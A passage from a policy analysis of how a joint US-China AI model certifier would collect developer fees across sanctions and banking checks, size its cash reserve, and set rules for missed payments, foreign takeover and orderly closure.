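| Its Chinese bank buys and sends dollars | The bank checks the contract, invoice and filing | The bank distrusts a new foreign payee, or an official asks it to wait |
| A bank in New York forwards the dollars | A sanctions check | The bank freezes the money if DeepSeek is blocked, or refuses the transfer out of caution |
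| The certifier's bank in Geneva accepts the money | The bank's own checks | The bank decides that the certifier is too risky a customer |
| The certifier tests the model | Chinese permission for an inspection, and US licences for any controlled technology it shares | Either government stops the visit or the exchange |

Paying in another currency could remove the New York bank from this list, and testing only through prompts would remove most of the export licensing. Almost all the remaining points of failure are in China, the most likely source of a government order against the payment.

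If the Chinese government collected the fee, the same $10 million would take a different path:

1. China signs an agreement with the certifier. If this is a treaty, the legislature has to ratify it, which took almost four months for WAICO.
2. The finance ministry approves a new charge, and an agency bills DeepSeek in yuan. DeepSeek no longer needs to buy foreign currency or file an overseas payment with the tax office.
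3. The ministry puts the money in its budget and releases it. If it paid in late December, as it has recently done with UN dues, the certifier would have to lend DeepSeek $10 million to test its models in the spring.
4. A Chinese bank sends $30 million for all three developers. If it sends dollars, they still pass through New York. Sanctions on DeepSeek would not normally block a ministry's payment, but the US Treasury might argue that a third of the money was really DeepSeek's.
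5. The certifier divides the money. If only $25 million arrives, the agreement has to say whose tests it will postpone.
6. DeepSeek gets the same permissions for the testing as before.

The government's involvement removes some paperwork for DeepSeek and makes a cautious local bank less likely to stop the payment. But it also requires a treaty and a budget decision, and ties DeepSeek's fee to those of Zhipu and Alibaba. American staff still could not test a blocked developer's model, even if Beijing had paid the fee.

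### How long reserves would last

For the example certifier, a reserve of six months' costs would be $50 million, and one of 12 months' costs would be $100 million.

If fees normally arrive evenly through the year, losing the Chinese fees would cost the certifier $2.5 million a month, so a $50 million reserve would last 20 months. Losing the American fees would cost it $5 million a month, and the reserve would last 10 months.

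The certifier would also have fewer models to test, so it could cut costs. As in the earlier calculation, it would eventually save $18 million a year without the Chinese firms and $36 million without the American ones. It would need time to end contracts and dismiss staff, so the table assumes that the savings start after six months.

| Fees that stop | Six-month reserve, no cuts | Six-month reserve, with cuts | 12-month reserve, no cuts | 12-month reserve, with cuts |
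|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 20 months | 41 months | 40 months | 91 months |
| American | 10 months | 16 months | 20 months | 41 months |
| Both | Under 7 months | Under 8 months | 13 months | 24 months |

If both groups leave, cuts barely help a certifier with the smaller reserve, because it spends $45 million of its $50 million before the savings begin. Its managers would have to start cutting in the first week.

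Recent disputes suggest roughly how large the certifier's reserve should be. Commerce's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Alibaba waited more than four months for a court ruling on its blacklisting. A reserve of six months' costs would cover interruptions like these even if every American developer stopped paying. But American engineers waited more than five years for a full fix to the standards problem caused by the Huawei listing, and no sensible reserve would last that long. Six months is a reasonable first target and 12 months a better one, but the certifier would have to shrink to survive a longer interruption.

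A 10 per cent surcharge on fees would raise $10 million a year and take five years to build up the smaller reserve. The certifier would be most vulnerable during those years, so it would do better to collect the money at the start. UNCITRAL suggests that its advisory centre might open only once commitments cover at least half of the expected budget for the first five years. For the example certifier that would be $250 million, more than donors are likely to promise, but signed fee contracts could count towards it. The certifier should also wait until developers from both countries have paid a deposit. Otherwise it might open with only American customers and find the Chinese ones reluctant to join.

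The certifier should invest the reserve cautiously. UNCITRAL notes that the endowment of the Advisory Centre on WTO Law earned less than its founders expected, and the centre had to rely on further donations. The certifier should also spread its money among several countries and currencies. If it kept half of a $50 million reserve in New York and the US Treasury blocked that half, the certifier would have only enough left to cover three months' costs.

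### Rules for a cut-off

The certifier needs to publish its rules before anyone stops paying. Rules that it wrote during a dispute would look like favours or punishments.

If payments stop, existing certificates should stay valid until they expire. A missed payment does not make a model more dangerous, and if the certifier withdrew the certificate, a government could hurt a developer's foreign sales just by stopping the fee. The public register should show when the certifier last examined the model and whether it still can. The certificate should cover only the version the certifier tested. If new evidence shows that the model no longer meets the standard, the certifier should publish that finding quickly, whether or not the developer has paid. The FRONTIER Act would give American verifiers seven days to report such a change.

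Developers that stop paying should get no new certificates, but the certifier should finish any test they have already paid for. If a published order forbids a developer from paying, the certifier could hold its place for up to a year and let it resume without a penalty. A developer that chooses not to pay would lose its place after, say, 60 days. A private request from an official not to pay is harder to classify, because the developer may be unable to prove it or afraid to mention it. Giving every developer a year would avoid this problem, but it would make withholding a fee as a threat less risky.

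US sanctions cover services as well as money, so the certifier could not avoid them by testing for free. If the Treasury blocked a developer, the certifier would have to get a licence or suspend its work for that developer.

Replacement money needs the strictest rules, since a rival power could use it to take over the certifier. If the American firms left and Beijing covered the $24 million shortfall that remained after cuts, Chinese money would make up 84 per cent of the certifier's income. The certifier should use its reserve first, then ask governments and charities in countries without frontier developers. It should refuse emergency money from the United States, China or their companies while the other side is not paying. Any emergency gift should come without conditions, be disclosed on its website within days and end after a year.

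Even without a takeover, American firms' share of the fees would rise to 86 per cent if the Chinese firms left and nobody replaced their money. The certifier could keep testing American models, but it should stop calling itself a joint body if Chinese developers have not returned after a year.

The certifier should also begin an orderly closure when its reserve falls to three months' costs, or $25 million. It should then stop accepting new applications, finish or refund the tests that developers have paid for, and return or destroy their confidential files. If it waited until the money ran out, it might have nobody left to guard the security plans of both countries' leading developers.
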